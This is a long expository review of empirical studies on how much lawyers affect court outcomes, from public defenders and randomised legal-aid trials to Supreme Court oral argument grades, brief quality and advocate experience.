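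Agan and colleagues think the most likely cause is that lawyers put less work into appointed cases, a form of what economists call moral hazard. Lawyers finished appointed cases about 13% faster than similar retained ones. In a 2010 survey, lawyers who gave figures for both kinds of case said they spent 16.3 hours on a typical appointed felony and 26.7 on a retained one. They also filed pretrial motions in 61% of appointed cases, compared with 70% of retained ones. Only 93 lawyers answered the survey, and fewer gave hours for both.

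The county's fees gave lawyers a reason to hurry their appointed cases. A lawyer could take a flat $500 for some guilty pleas, which covers two and a half hours at the $200 an hour that a typical San Antonio criminal lawyer charged. In 2009 the county began offering flat fees for dismissals too. Compared with the same lawyers' paying clients, appointed clients then became less likely to plead guilty and more likely to get a deferred judgment, which ends in dismissal if the defendant stays out of trouble. But outright dismissals, which the new fees rewarded, did not become more common, so the change is weak evidence that fees drove the results.

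### Plea bargaining

In Philadelphia murder cases, public defenders' clients were about as likely as other defendants to be convicted of something, but much less likely to be sentenced to life in prison. Plea bargaining is the most natural explanation, since a client who pleads guilty to a lesser charge avoids the sentence for murder. Having a public defender raised the chance of a guilty plea by 21 percentage points, a 76% increase.

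Public defenders and appointed lawyers may have differed in more than bargaining. Among defendants who did not plead guilty, about 66% of those first assigned to the public defender were found guilty of at least one offense, compared with 72% of those first assigned to an appointed lawyer. Anderson and Heaton could not tell how much of this gap came from better work at trial and how much from a better choice of cases to try, because the lawyer, the client and the prosecutor all help make that choice.

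Iyengar tried to make a similar separation in the federal courts, where about 95% of defendants pleaded guilty. She wrote the expected sentence as

E(S) = P·Sₚ + (1 − P)·Sₜ

where P is the chance of a guilty plea, Sₚ is the average sentence after a plea and Sₜ is the average sentence in all other cases, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero. She estimated each part separately for the two types of lawyer. By this measure, appointed lawyers' clients could expect 7.76 more months in prison. A little over half of the difference came from how well the lawyers bargained and the rest from which cases they chose to settle. Appointed lawyers were also more than 8 points less likely to get a plea to a lesser charge. That mattered because sentencing rules then left federal judges little discretion once the charge was fixed.

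The split is less certain than the overall gap. It depends on the assumption, which Anderson and Heaton chose not to make, that the recorded facts capture every important difference between the cases each type of lawyer settled. The pattern also varied by crime. Appointed lawyers' clients got sentences about 17 months longer than public defenders' clients in weapons cases, the largest gap against them, but about two and a half months shorter in immigration cases.

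A guilty plea is not always a sign of good work. In San Antonio, appointed clients pleaded more often, not less, and had fewer of their cases dismissed. Most of the difference in pleas came from no-contest pleas, in which the defendant accepts conviction without admitting guilt. These were 16 percentage points more common among appointed clients, and about 6 points of that gap remained when the same lawyer handled both appointed and retained cases. Fees may explain why the places differ. Appointed lawyers in Philadelphia earned more by going to trial, and those in federal courts were paid by the hour, with a higher rate for time in court during much of the period. In San Antonio, appointed lawyers earned the most per hour by ending cases quickly.

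### Preparation, investigators and the courtroom

Philadelphia paid an appointed lawyer a flat fee to prepare a murder case, $1,333 if it ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 a day in court. The lawyer earned nothing more for extra preparation. Anderson and Heaton calculate that lawyers who put in the hours typical of a federal death penalty trial would have made just over $2 an hour. In one capital case, the appointed lawyer never met his client before the trial and could recall only one phone call, which lasted less than half an hour.

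The public defenders were salaried, and two of them worked on every murder case. Their unit also had three investigators and three mitigation specialists, who look into a defendant's life for reasons to give a lighter sentence. The unit could hire expert witnesses with its own funds, while an appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for the money and was sometimes refused. Public defenders also spent more time with their clients, which made it easier to persuade a frightened young man to accept a reasonable offer, though one appointed lawyer told Anderson and Heaton that time with the client was "highly overrated".

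These accounts come from interviews with twenty judges and lawyers, so they can suggest causes but not measure them. Anderson had also spent eight years as a lawyer at the Defender Association, although in a different unit. Low pay for appointed lawyers does not fully explain public defenders' better results, since a gap also appeared in San Francisco, where guidelines call for similar pay for both groups. The San Francisco public defenders had a median of 6 years of experience, compared with 22 for the appointed lawyers, but they had handled far more of the court's cases and had attended higher-ranked law schools. Such differences accounted for nearly all of the gap in convictions but almost none of the gap in prison terms, and adjusting for them made both estimates much less certain.

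Many lawyers believe that a defendant does better with one lawyer throughout than with a new one at each hearing. Abrams and Goonetilleke tested this in *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (2025) at the Defender Association, which had passed clients facing less serious felony charges from lawyer to lawyer. (Abrams was also an author of the Las Vegas study.) In 2015 and 2016 the office began keeping the same trial lawyer on a case if the trial was postponed, introducing the change in a few courtrooms at a time. Abrams and Goonetilleke compared the change in results in those courtrooms with the change elsewhere. Convictions rose by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance, and no outcome clearly improved.

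Under the reform, clients still had different lawyers at earlier stages, so having a single lawyer from start to finish might still help. But changing lawyers may also have advantages. A lawyer who handles one stage every day gets to know its judges and prosecutors, and a second lawyer may notice what the first one missed. In San Francisco, 52% of public defenders' clients changed lawyers within the office, while 21% of appointed lawyers' clients changed lawyers, yet the public defenders got better results.

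The gaps in outcomes between types of lawyer overstate how far advocacy changed adjudicators' minds, because better plea bargains, more preparation and more investigators could produce much of the difference. Some of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought the appointed lawyers were at least as good at trial as the public defenders but lacked preparation.

The most direct courtroom evidence comes from 89 cases in the Philadelphia study in which one defendant had a public defender and a co-defendant had an appointed lawyer. In these cases, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients. A judge or jury decided each acquittal, and the co-defendants faced the same police investigation. But the comparison uses the lawyer each defendant ended up with, not the one first assigned, so selection may have affected the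 result. The prosecution may also have had more evidence against one defendant than the other, and some acquittals may have come from evidence that an investigator found rather than from better argument.

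## Having a lawyer compared with having none

Many people in civil disputes have no lawyer. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1993 estimate that lawyers represented 98% of landlords in New York City's Housing Court but only 12% of tenants. A layperson arguing alone against a professional is the widest gap in advocacy quality that courts regularly see. A party should therefore gain no more from replacing a weak lawyer with a strong one than from having a lawyer instead of none.

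Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't is a poor measure of a lawyer's skill, however. If the tenant with the broken boiler had gone to court alone, she might not have known that her lease let her withhold rent, or she might have missed the hearing or signed a settlement she could not afford. Any competent lawyer would have prevented these mistakes without being unusually persuasive. The comparison combines the effects of argument, bargaining, evidence and procedure, so argument usually accounts for only part of the difference.

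The gap between having a good lawyer and having none can understate the gap between a good lawyer and a bad one where judges help people who have no lawyer. A judge who would ask an unrepresented tenant about her text messages may leave those questions to her lawyer if she has one, even a very bad one. The tenant could then do worse with a bad lawyer than with none.

### Trials that offered lawyers at random

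Legal aid offices have to turn people away, and some have let researchers choose by lot who gets an offer of help.

| Trial | Help for people who got no offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evictions, New York City Housing Court | None | Judgment against the tenant: 32% with an offer, 52% without |
| Unemployment appeals, Massachusetts | Names of other legal services | Claimant won: 76% with an offer, 72% without |
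| Evictions, a Massachusetts District Court | Limited legal help | Tenant kept the home: about two-thirds with an offer, one-third without |
| Evictions, Massachusetts Housing Court | Referral to a lawyer for the day | No statistically significant difference |

In 1993 and 1994, Seron and colleagues recruited tenants from the queue at the clerk's office in Manhattan, all of them poor and facing eviction over unpaid rent. Sealed envelopes determined which tenants were offered a volunteer lawyer, with 134 tenants in each group. Seron and colleagues describe the 20-point gap between the groups as independent of the merits, because chance had spread strong and weak cases across both. The lawyers may have brought out good defences that the tenants would have missed, so the gap doesn't show that they won cases that deserved to lose.

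Most of the volunteers came from corporate law firms and had little or no experience of housing law. Few handled more than two of the cases, but legal aid staff guided them closely. According to those staff, the lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated time to pay, pursued the welfare agency for missing payments and obtained rent reductions for neglected repairs. Much of this work was bargaining and paperwork. Attendance also mattered. Of the tenants who were not offered a lawyer, 28% defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16% of those who were. If every default led to a judgment, defaults could account for 12 of the 20 percentage points.

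Bargaining could not explain the result of the unemployment trial, because the appeals cannot be settled. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) tested offers of help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent clients. The claimants' cases were going before an administrative law judge, who hears the evidence afresh. Of 207 claimants, 78 were offered help. They won slightly more often than the others, but the difference could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the effect of an offer on the win rate ran from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16.

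The trial's results are therefore compatible with a moderate benefit but make a very large one unlikely. Cases with an offer also took longer to reach a decision, about 53 days compared with 37 for the others, probably because the students needed time to prepare. About a third of the Bureau's clients were people whom the agency had wrongly refused at first, and the delay would have made many of them wait longer for their money.

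Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that people who telephoned the Bureau were already likely to win. Among claimants appealing a refusal, 65% of those without an offer won, compared with 47% across the state. Lawyers may have little to add for people organised enough to seek them out early. Greiner and Pattanayak do not blame poor lawyering, since the students had a strong reputation.

The two other trials compared full representation with a smaller amount of legal help, so neither shows the effect of having a lawyer rather than none. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) found that an offer of full representation in a district court roughly doubled the share of tenants who kept their homes. The trial had 129 cases, according to the poverty research centre J-PAL (*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*). The sample is small,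 but chance would rarely produce so wide a gap. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (2012), by the same researchers, found that in the specialist Housing Court an offer of full representation had no clear advantage over a referral to a lawyer who helps tenants on the day.

The contrast has several possible causes. In *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides on the two trials, Greiner and colleagues point to differences in how the legal aid offices found and screened clients. The lawyers' styles also differed: those in the District Court were more confrontational, while those in the Housing Court brokered more deals. Because these differences occurred together, two trials cannot separate their effects. Success for the confrontational lawyers also would not prove that they persuaded judges, because a landlord who expects a long fight may offer better terms.

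### Being offered a lawyer and using one

Only 56% of the New York tenants who got an offer ended up with a lawyer. The programme originally planned to give some of them only advice or a paralegal's help, and it provided lawyers unevenly after dropping that plan. Of the tenants without an offer, 4% found lawyers themselves. In the unemployment trial, more than 90% of claimants with an offer had a representative, but so did about 39% of those without an offer.

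A legal aid office needs to know the effect of offering help, because it can't make anyone accept help or stop anyone finding it elsewhere. The effect of an offer is usually smaller than the effect of having a lawyer. Some readers urged Greiner and Pattanayak to compare claimants who had lawyers with claimants who did not, but they refused. A claimant who keeps looking after one office turns her down is probably persistent and articulate, and she might have won alone. The students also apparently passed some claimants' names to another legal aid office, and they may have chosen the most sympathetic ones, which would distort the comparison in a different way.

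One can avoid this problem by dividing the effect of the offer by the change in representation, as Anderson and Heaton did for murder cases. In New York, the offer cut judgments against tenants by 20 percentage points and raised the share of tenants with lawyers by 52 points. Dividing 20 by 52 implies that having a lawyer cut judgments by about 38 points, if the offer helped only by providing one. That estimate is probably too high, since some tenants who never got a lawyer may have received advice.

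Seron and colleagues instead highlight a 29-point gap, between 22% of represented tenants and 51% of unrepresented ones. The division gives a larger number, so these percentages may come from directly comparing tenants who had a lawyer with those who didn't. The 20-point effect of the offer is the safest of the three figures. For unemployment appeals, the estimated effect of using a representative ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, a range too wide to be useful.

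### Later evidence from evictions and bail hearings

New York City later began offering free lawyers to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* used the programme's gradual introduction and court data from 2016 to 2019 to estimate the lawyers' effect. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession, and the sums awarded against them were smaller. This evidence comes from a large, real programme, whereas the 2001 trial covered 268 tenants. But lawyers were not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on the assumption that, without the programme, outcomes would have changed in much the same way in the areas that got it early and those that got it late.

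Lawyers have less time for slow work in bail hearings than in evictions. The court decides, often within minutes, whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail and whether he must pay to get out. A lawyer can still present new facts, such as a steady job, but has little time to investigate, so argument probably accounts for more of the lawyer's effect.

*The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2022) examines what happened when defendants in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a public defender at their first hearing. Courts there used cash bail and detention less often when a lawyer was present, according to *Legal Representation at Initial Bail Hearings* (Hartley, 2023). The effects were weaker in two randomised trials in Texas counties. *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance* (Greiner, 2025) reports that lawyers lowered bail amounts in one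 county but had limited effects on whether defendants went free. Defendants who can't pay the lower amount stay in jail. Given the Texas results, the Pennsylvania result may not be typical.

### Asylum cases

Much larger gaps appear in studies that simply compare people with and without lawyers. *The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur, 2010) combined twelve studies of American civil cases and expressed each gap as an odds ratio, which is the odds of winning with a lawyer divided by the odds without one. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The ratios ranged from 1.19 to 13.79 and averaged about 6.5 in ordinary courts. If people without lawyers win 20% of the time, a ratio of 6.5 implies that people with lawyers win 62% of the time, about three times as often.

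About 92% of the cases behind that average are asylum applications, so it mostly describes immigration cases. The asylum applications come from two studies, neither of which assigned lawyers at random. Lawyers may choose applicants with better evidence, and applicants who speak good English may find lawyers more easily.

This kind of selection could produce a large odds ratio by itself. Suppose that strong asylum claims succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 10%, with or without a lawyer. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of each, and that lawyers take 80% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones. Represented applicants would then win 50% of their cases and unrepresented applicants would win 20%. The odds ratio would be 4, even though having a lawyer made no difference to any result.

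The asylum figures therefore cannot show how much of the gap lawyers cause. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of studies of representation, including these two, and concluded that only two earlier ones, both randomised, gave credible numbers. They stress that an untrustworthy estimate may still be correct. The New York eviction trial, one of the two they trusted, suggests that real effects can be large. Its results imply that the odds of avoiding a judgment were about 2.3 times as high for tenants offered a lawyer. Sandefur calculates that the odds of keeping the apartment were 4.4 times as high for tenants who had one. Neither figure transfers directly to asylum, where the law, the evidence and the opponent are different.

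### Procedure, opponents and active judges

Sandefur's synthesis suggests that lawyers matter most where the procedure is hard for a layperson. She rated the difficulty of each type of case using a survey in which Chicago lawyers described the documents and procedures in their own field. Welfare benefit hearings were rated the least difficult and had an average odds ratio of only 1.4. In fields of roughly average difficulty, such as tax, eviction and asylum, the ratio was 6.5 in ordinary courts and 7.6 in tribunals and small claims courts. The contrast depends on just two welfare studies from the 1970s, and selection may be stronger in some fields than others. None of the twelve studies covered highly complex fields.

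Her later synthesis, *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), found that lawyers' impact was largest in the least complex fields of law, according to Jotwell. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because a field with simple legal doctrine may still have complicated procedure. A tenant may lose an eviction case that involves simple law because they don't know which form to file. Jotwell adds that people in the more sophisticated fields have often been to court before and know how it works.

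The later synthesis also covered advocates who were not lawyers. Sandefur told the University of Illinois News Bureau that these specialised workers did somewhat worse than lawyers, but that the gap was much smaller than the one between lawyers and people on their own. Selection could affect this comparison too, but if the comparison holds, most of the advantage of having a lawyer comes from competent help of any kind, and a more gifted advocate would add less.

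Having no lawyer should be a greater disadvantage when the opponent has one. A landlord's lawyer, for example, knows which terms to propose and which of the tenant's mistakes to exploit. The twelve studies cannot isolate this effect because some recorded only whether one side had a lawyer.

A judge can do part of a missing lawyer's work. In the Massachusetts unemployment appeals, an agency official had already collected documents, and the judge questioned every witness first. If the judge asks a claimant why she left her job and whether she complained first, the claimant may tell the same story that a lawyer would have drawn out. Greiner and Pattanayak consider this, along with the fairly simple issues in these cases, a plausible reason why the offer of help made so little difference. They did not vary how the judges behaved, so their experiment cannot confirm it.

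The New York trial gives reason not to expect too much from active judges. The court sent the tenants in the trial to three judges with a reputation for fairness and for helping people without lawyers. The offer of a lawyer still cut judgments against tenants by 20 percentage points, and Seron and colleagues think the effect might have been even bigger before other judges. A judge cannot question a tenant who fails to appear, and is not usually present when she negotiates. In Sandefur's data, the gap between people with and without lawyers was no smaller in simplified tribunals, although her figure for tribunals and small claims courts in fields of average difficulty comes from only about 600 cases.

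AI programs could help people without lawyers do some of what a lawyer would do, such as finding a defence, completing a form and tracking deadlines. The evidence on human help suggests that this could matter more than polishing what a person says to the judge. Measuring the benefit would again require offering the help to people chosen at random.

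## Oral argument, briefs and experienced advocates in appeal courts

Argument makes up more of what a lawyer can contribute on appeal than in the first court, because the record is fixed, the dispute is mostly about law, and most other ways of helping the client are gone. If the tenant with the broken boiler loses and appeals, the appeal judges will not normally hear witnesses or look at a letter she has just found. They will rely on the lease and text messages already in the record and decide whether the first court was right about what "in writing" means.

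Before the hearing, each side files a brief, a written argument that sets out its view of the law and the past decisions that support it. At the hearing, called oral argument, each side's lawyer speaks for a limited time and the judges interrupt with questions.

Appeals also tend to raise the kind of question that argument should influence most. The U.S. Supreme Court chooses its own cases, mostly difficult ones. Researchers have also tested AI models on appeals that divided the judges. But argument isn't the only influence, since a lawyer also helps decide whether to appeal and on which points, and the judges may know her from earlier cases.

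### Justice Blackmun's grades

Harry Blackmun sat on the Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994 and graded the lawyers who argued before him, in notes he made on the bench. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, used the grades to test whether better oral argument wins votes. They randomly sampled 539 cases, about 14% of those the Court decided after argument in that period. Blackmun graded in letters until 1974, then out of 100, and from 1978 on a scale of one to eight, so they converted each grade into standard deviations above or below the average for its scale.

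Lawyers one would expect to argue well tended to get higher grades. In a follow-up article, *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*, Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (2007) report that the most experienced advocates scored about 7 points more than beginners on a 100-point scale, other things being equal. Private lawyers based in Washington scored 2.5 points more than lawyers elsewhere, and former Supreme Court clerks scored 1.7 points more than other lawyers. All the factors together explained 19% of the variation in grades. The rest may reflect how well the lawyer did on the day, or the case she had to argue.

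Johnson and colleagues subtracted the grade of the respondent's lawyer from the grade of the lawyer for the petitioner, the side that lost in the court below and wants the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. They found that a justice was much more likely to vote for the side whose oral argument got the higher grade, after controlling for the justice's ideology and the lawyers' experience and standing.

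Corley and Feldman (2023), in *Does Quality Matter?*, repeated the analysis with 489 of the same cases and added measures of the briefs. Their model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.31 + 0.52G + 0.61I + 0.57L + 0.015C − 0.036W + u

where p is the probability that a justice votes for the petitioner. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning the vote. G is the petitioner's lead in oral argument grades, and I is how close the petitioner's position is to the justice's own ideology, based on scores that place each justice on a liberal-to-conservative scale. L records whether only one side had an elite lawyer. C and W are the petitioner's leads in precedents cited and in writing quality, and u is the pull of the particular case, meaning whatever else made the justices lean the same way.

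When all factors are average, a justice has a 62% chance of voting for the petitioner. The chance rises to 74% if the petitioner's relative grade is one standard deviation better than average, and to 83% if it is two better. It falls to 48% if the grade is one standard deviation worse than average, and to 35% if it is two worse.

That 26-point swing, from 48% to 74%, applies to a case with an average pull. Many cases were far more lopsided, and in those even a much better argument would win few extra votes. The pull of individual cases had a standard deviation of about 2.7 in log-odds, roughly five times the effect of a one-standard-deviation lead in grades. Averaged over all cases, the estimated swing is about 14 points, from roughly 49% to 63%.

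### Whether the grades measure the lawyer or the case

Jeffrey Lax, a political scientist, objected in comments on the blog The Monkey Cage that a lawyer's grade may reflect the strength of the underlying case. If the law favours one side, its lawyer has better material, gives better answers and earns a higher grade. The justices then vote for that side because of the law, and would have done so even if the lawyer had argued badly. Lax added that people with winnable cases can probably attract better lawyers.

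Johnson and colleagues' model does not control for the strength of each side's case, an objection they had anticipated in a footnote. They replied that the cases the Supreme Court decides are difficult ones in which neither side is clearly right. They also wanted results that applied to every area of law, and including the facts of each case would have made that hard. Lax agreed that the cases are generally hard but not that they are evenly balanced. He thought that without the facts, they could not claim that argument caused the votes.

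Corley and Feldman's estimates show that a small imbalance would be enough for his objection to hold. A lead of one standard deviation in grades went with a change of about 0.55 in log-odds, while the effects of individual cases had a standard deviation of 2.7. Even if argument changed no votes, a correlation of only about 0.2 (0.55 divided by 2.7) between the grades and the strength of the case would be enough to produce the whole result. It would be surprising if a judge's grades had no such correlation.

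Some of Blackmun's notes suggest that he tried to judge the lawyer separately from the case. In a dispute over a treasure ship, he wrote that the respondent's lawyer had made the most of "a thin, tough case" and gave him 6 out of 8, when the average was 4.9. In another case, he wrote that the argument had persuaded him to reverse the lower court, yet he gave the lawyer only a 5.

Petitioners' lawyers also got slightly lower grades than respondents' lawyers, although petitioners win more often. Johnson and colleagues take this as some evidence that Blackmun was not just rewarding the likely winner. The evidence is weak because the petitioner's usual advantage is small compared with the differences between individual cases, so grades could loosely follow the strength of the case without showing that advantage.

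Johnson and colleagues also analysed Blackmun's notes in 70 cases and found that 95% of the sentences concerned the substance of the arguments. They conclude that he was grading substance, not delivery. If so, Lax's objection is harder to dismiss, because the substance of an argument depends more on the strength of the case than its delivery does.

Another concern is that Blackmun gave high grades to whichever side he already preferred, but evidence from the other justices' votes largely removes it. McAtee and McGuire (2007), in *Lawyers, Justices, and Issue Salience*, reused the grades for cases from 1977 to 1982 and found that leaving out Blackmun's own vote made no meaningful difference. His preferences would not predict his colleagues' votes unless they shared them. But this check doesn't address Lax's main objection, because a strong legal position can influence all nine justices.

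The control for ideology is also crude. It combines Blackmun's position in a given year with whether the lawyer argued the liberal or the conservative side, so it treats all lawyers on the liberal side that year alike. Lax pointed out that Blackmun might have marked down a lawyer for taking a more extreme position than he liked. If so, the model would count his disagreement as poor argument by the lawyer.

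McAtee and McGuire expected advocacy to matter less in prominent cases, on which the justices already have firm views. They found that the grades predicted votes in less prominent cases but not in prominent ones, which fits the idea that argument persuades judges who have not made up their minds. However, the estimate for prominent cases was so imprecise that the true effect there could have been just as large. The same pattern could also arise without any persuasion if the strength of the legal case counts for less when justices vote on ideology.

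A better test would compare different performances in the same case, but the Court heard argument twice in only nine of the sampled cases, far too few for such a comparison. The grades are therefore good evidence that votes correlate with the quality of oral argument, but they can't show how much of the 14-point swing would remain if the two lawyers swapped sides.

### Briefs

Corley and Feldman point out that the original study left out the briefs, which many judges and lawyers think matter more than oral argument. Chief Justice John Roberts has called oral argument "the tip of the iceberg". Carter Phillips, who has argued more than 80 cases in the Supreme Court, said that the decision-making process is 99.9% based on the briefs.

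Johnson and colleagues accept that a lawyer who argues well has probably filed a good brief too, so the grades for oral argument may capture some of the brief's influence. This matters to a lawyer deciding how to divide her time between the two, but less for measuring how persuadable judges are, since both are advocacy on a fixed record.

Corley and Feldman used BriefCatch, an editing program for lawyers, to score each brief's writing on features such as sentence length, transitions and freedom from jargon. As a rough measure of substance, they counted the Supreme Court precedents each brief cited. They expected the justices to favour the side with the better brief on both measures.

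The study found no association between writing quality and votes. Better-written briefs did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance. A large benefit is unlikely, because even at the top of the estimate's 95% range, a lead of one standard deviation in writing quality would raise the chance of winning a justice's vote by only about 2 percentage points in an average case. Scores from Grammarly, a general writing program, gave much the same result.

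The number of precedents did predict votes. When the petitioner's lead in precedents was one standard deviation (about 20 citations) above average, a justice's chance of voting for the petitioner rose from 62% to 69%. The evidence is not strong, because Corley and Feldman tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. On their rounded figures, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

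They conclude that the justices respond more to substance than to style. But Lax's objection applies to citations too, because the side the law favours has more precedents to cite. The justices and their clerks might have found those precedents on their own, in which case the brief would have changed nothing.

Other studies of style have reached different results. Feldman's earlier study, from 2016, found that justices tended to vote for the side with the better-written brief, but it did not control for oral argument. Black and colleagues found that parties whose briefs used less emotional language were more likely to win a justice's vote, and that petitioners with more readable briefs were less likely to win. The studies measured style in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

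Several justices have said that bad writing damages a case. Roberts said he loses confidence in the substance of a badly written brief. He could be right about the worst briefs even if Corley and Feldman are right about the rest. Most of the briefs in their sample scored within about five points of the average of 74 out of 100, so they mainly compared competent professional writing.

The effect of the oral argument grades remained after controlling for the briefs, which makes it less likely that the grades only reflected good writing or a long list of precedents. Other qualities could still contribute to the effect. A well-chosen line of argument, for example, might appear in both the brief and the speech, and neither measure of the brief would detect it.

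### How often argument changes a judge's mind

Judges can also record whether an argument changed their minds, which avoids having to grade the lawyers. Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, judges on the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, compared their views of each case before and after oral argument from September 1982 to June 1983 and published the results in 1984. According to Johnson and colleagues, Bright's view changed in 31% of cases and Arnold's in 17%.

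Most other figures are estimates from memory. The American Academy of Appellate Lawyers (2015) states that federal appeal judges report changing their view of the outcome in about 10 to 20% of argued cases. Wolfson (2002), who was an appeal judge in Illinois, estimated in *Oral Argument* that argument changed or made up minds in 5 to 10% of the cases his court heard, and said this might be generous.

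| Judges | Kind of evidence | Argued cases in which argument changed the judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| Myron Bright | Record kept at the time | 31% |
| Richard Arnold | Record kept at the time | 17% (26 of 157) |
| Federal appeal judges | Judges' own reports | About 10 to 20% |
| Wolfson | Estimate for his court | 5 to 10%, including minds not yet made up |

Wolfson also questioned sixteen judges on his court. He asked how often oral argument had affected their decision in any way, and the answers ranged from never to always. He also asked how often, in the cases where it had some effect, it had changed their mind about an issue. Ten of the judges said 5% or less, and nobody said more than 20%. The figures would be lower as a share of all argued cases. For example, a judge who felt some effect in 40% of cases, and changed her mind in 5% of those, would have changed it in only 2% of all cases.

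The records Bright and Arnold kept are better evidence than recollections, but they cover only two judges. The two sat on the same court in the same months, yet one changed his view almost twice as often as the other. Some of that gap may come from differences in the cases they heard. Judges may also differ in how firm a view they form from the briefs, and a judge who is undecided before argument has less of a view to change.

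These percentages compare a judge's view before the hearing with her view afterwards. They don't measure persuadability, which depends on what would have happened with a better or worse lawyer. A judge may change her mind because her own question exposed a flaw that any competent lawyer might have had to admit. But a judge whose view stays the same may have been close to changing it until a good lawyer answered her doubts.

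Ruggero Aldisert, a judge on another federal appeals court, said that when he changed his mind at oral argument, it was usually because the lawyer had failed to live up to the brief, rather than because the opponent had argued well. If this is common, a weak oral argument may hurt a case more than a brilliant one helps it.

The percentages also apply only to cases that reach oral argument. Wolfson's court heard argument in about a quarter of the cases it decided, and it chose the ones with interesting or troublesome legal issues. If argument changed a judge's mind in 10% of those, it did so in only about 2.5% of all the appeals the court decided. That judge's new vote would change the result only if the other judges on the panel disagreed with one another or changed their minds too.

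### Experienced advocates

Researchers can count a lawyer's past appearances more easily than they can grade her arguments. McGuire found in 1995 that Supreme Court lawyers with more experience than their opponents were more likely to win. McAtee and McGuire later estimated how much experience helped, controlling for ideology, the kind of party on each side and Blackmun's grades. If the petitioner's lawyer had argued three previous cases and the respondent's lawyer one, a justice's chance of voting for the petitioner rose from 65% to 70%. The same two-case lead raised it only to 66% if the lawyers had argued thirteen and eleven.

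The smaller gain at high levels of experience is partly an assumption, because McAtee and McGuire used the logarithm of each lawyer's number of past cases, which gives later cases less weight regardless of the data. They also treated each justice's vote in a case as separate evidence, although all nine had heard the same lawyers. Their 954 votes came from only about a hundred cases, so the results are less certain than they appear.

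Johnson and colleagues got the opposite result from an overlapping set of cases. Blackmun gave experienced lawyers higher grades, but among lawyers with the same grade, the more experienced ones won fewer votes. McAtee and McGuire suspect a problem with the data. Both teams counted past appearances in the same way, yet their measures of experience correlated at only 0.62, so at least one of them must contain a good deal of error.

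In the federal appeals courts, one level below the Supreme Court, lawyers' expertise may matter mainly when it falls below an adequate level. Haire, Hartley and Lindquist studied claims over defective products in *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking in the U.S. Courts* (1999) and found that lawyers' expertise was sometimes related to the result. Their findings suggest that lawyers below a minimum level of expertise are less likely to win a judge's support. They suggest that these lawyers either don't know the law and procedure well enough or bring appeals with little chance of success. Only the first explanation concerns how well lawyers persuade judges.

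A 2007 paper by Szmer and colleagues examines lawyers' experience in the Supreme Court of Canada. McAtee and McGuire cite it as evidence that lawyers play a similar role in appeal courts outside the United States.

### The Solicitor General

The Solicitor General, whose office represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, is the most successful advocate there. The office wins about 70% of the cases in which the government takes part. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, the Solicitor General had argued an average of 34 previous cases, the office's assistants 15, and lawyers from outside the government just over one.

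The Solicitor General's office has other advantages besides experience. It chooses which of the government's defeats to take to the Supreme Court, so it can avoid bringing weak cases. It also has a reputation for candour. Justice Lewis Powell once supported giving the Solicitor General time to argue because he might be "more helpful than the more partisan counsel".

In 1998 McGuire reported that an opponent's experience could cancel out the government's advantage, but Black and Owens later questioned that conclusion. McAtee and McGuire found that a given amount of experience helped the government's lawyers about as much as it helped others. The government's lawyers had no clear advantage beyond experience and argument in a simple model that included Blackmun's grades, but they did have one in a fuller model that also accounted for ideology and the parties' status.

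*Human Capital in Court* (Nelson and Epstein, 2022) compares only lawyers who argued against the office, so the comparison does not depend on why the office wins so often. It covers all 1,080 cases from the 1980 to 2017 terms in which the office represented one side in oral argument, and tests whether private lawyers who had argued in the Court before did better than first-timers. It uses matching, which compares experienced lawyers with novices who are similar in other recorded ways. Experienced lawyers were consistently more likely to win the case and the votes of individual justices.

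A summary of the study, *How Much Does Attorney Experience Matter at SCOTUS*, reports that experienced lawyers were 14% more likely to win than novices. If novices won 30% of their cases against the government, experienced lawyers would win about 34%, or 44% if the figure refers to percentage points.

Matching cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as how promising a case looked to the lawyer who took it. Studying cases against the government reduces this problem. Experienced lawyers often take such cases for free because appearing in the Court is valuable to them whether they win or lose. Clients therefore don't need to be rich to get an experienced lawyer, and lawyers have less reason to wait for an easy case. But lawyers compete fiercely for these cases, and the best-known lawyers may be able to choose among them.

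### Skill, case selection and reputation

A more recent study by George, Yoon and Gulati found only a small advantage for the most experienced lawyers. It covered 7,077 Supreme Court cases from 1970 to 2023 in which lawyers argued for private parties. Lat's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* reports that first-time advocates for the petitioner won 55.2% of cases against other first-timers and 51.8% against lawyers who had argued more than ten times, a difference of about 3 percentage points. Lawyers making their tenth appearance won 56.0% of the time, and those making their twenty-fifth or later appearance won 56.6%.

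These are simple win rates, so selection could distort them in either direction. Yoon told Lat the data showed no sign that lawyers with high win rates were picking easy cases. But one advocate his team interviewed said winning was very important to certain colleagues, and George thought it would be unsurprising if lawyers considered their chances of winning.

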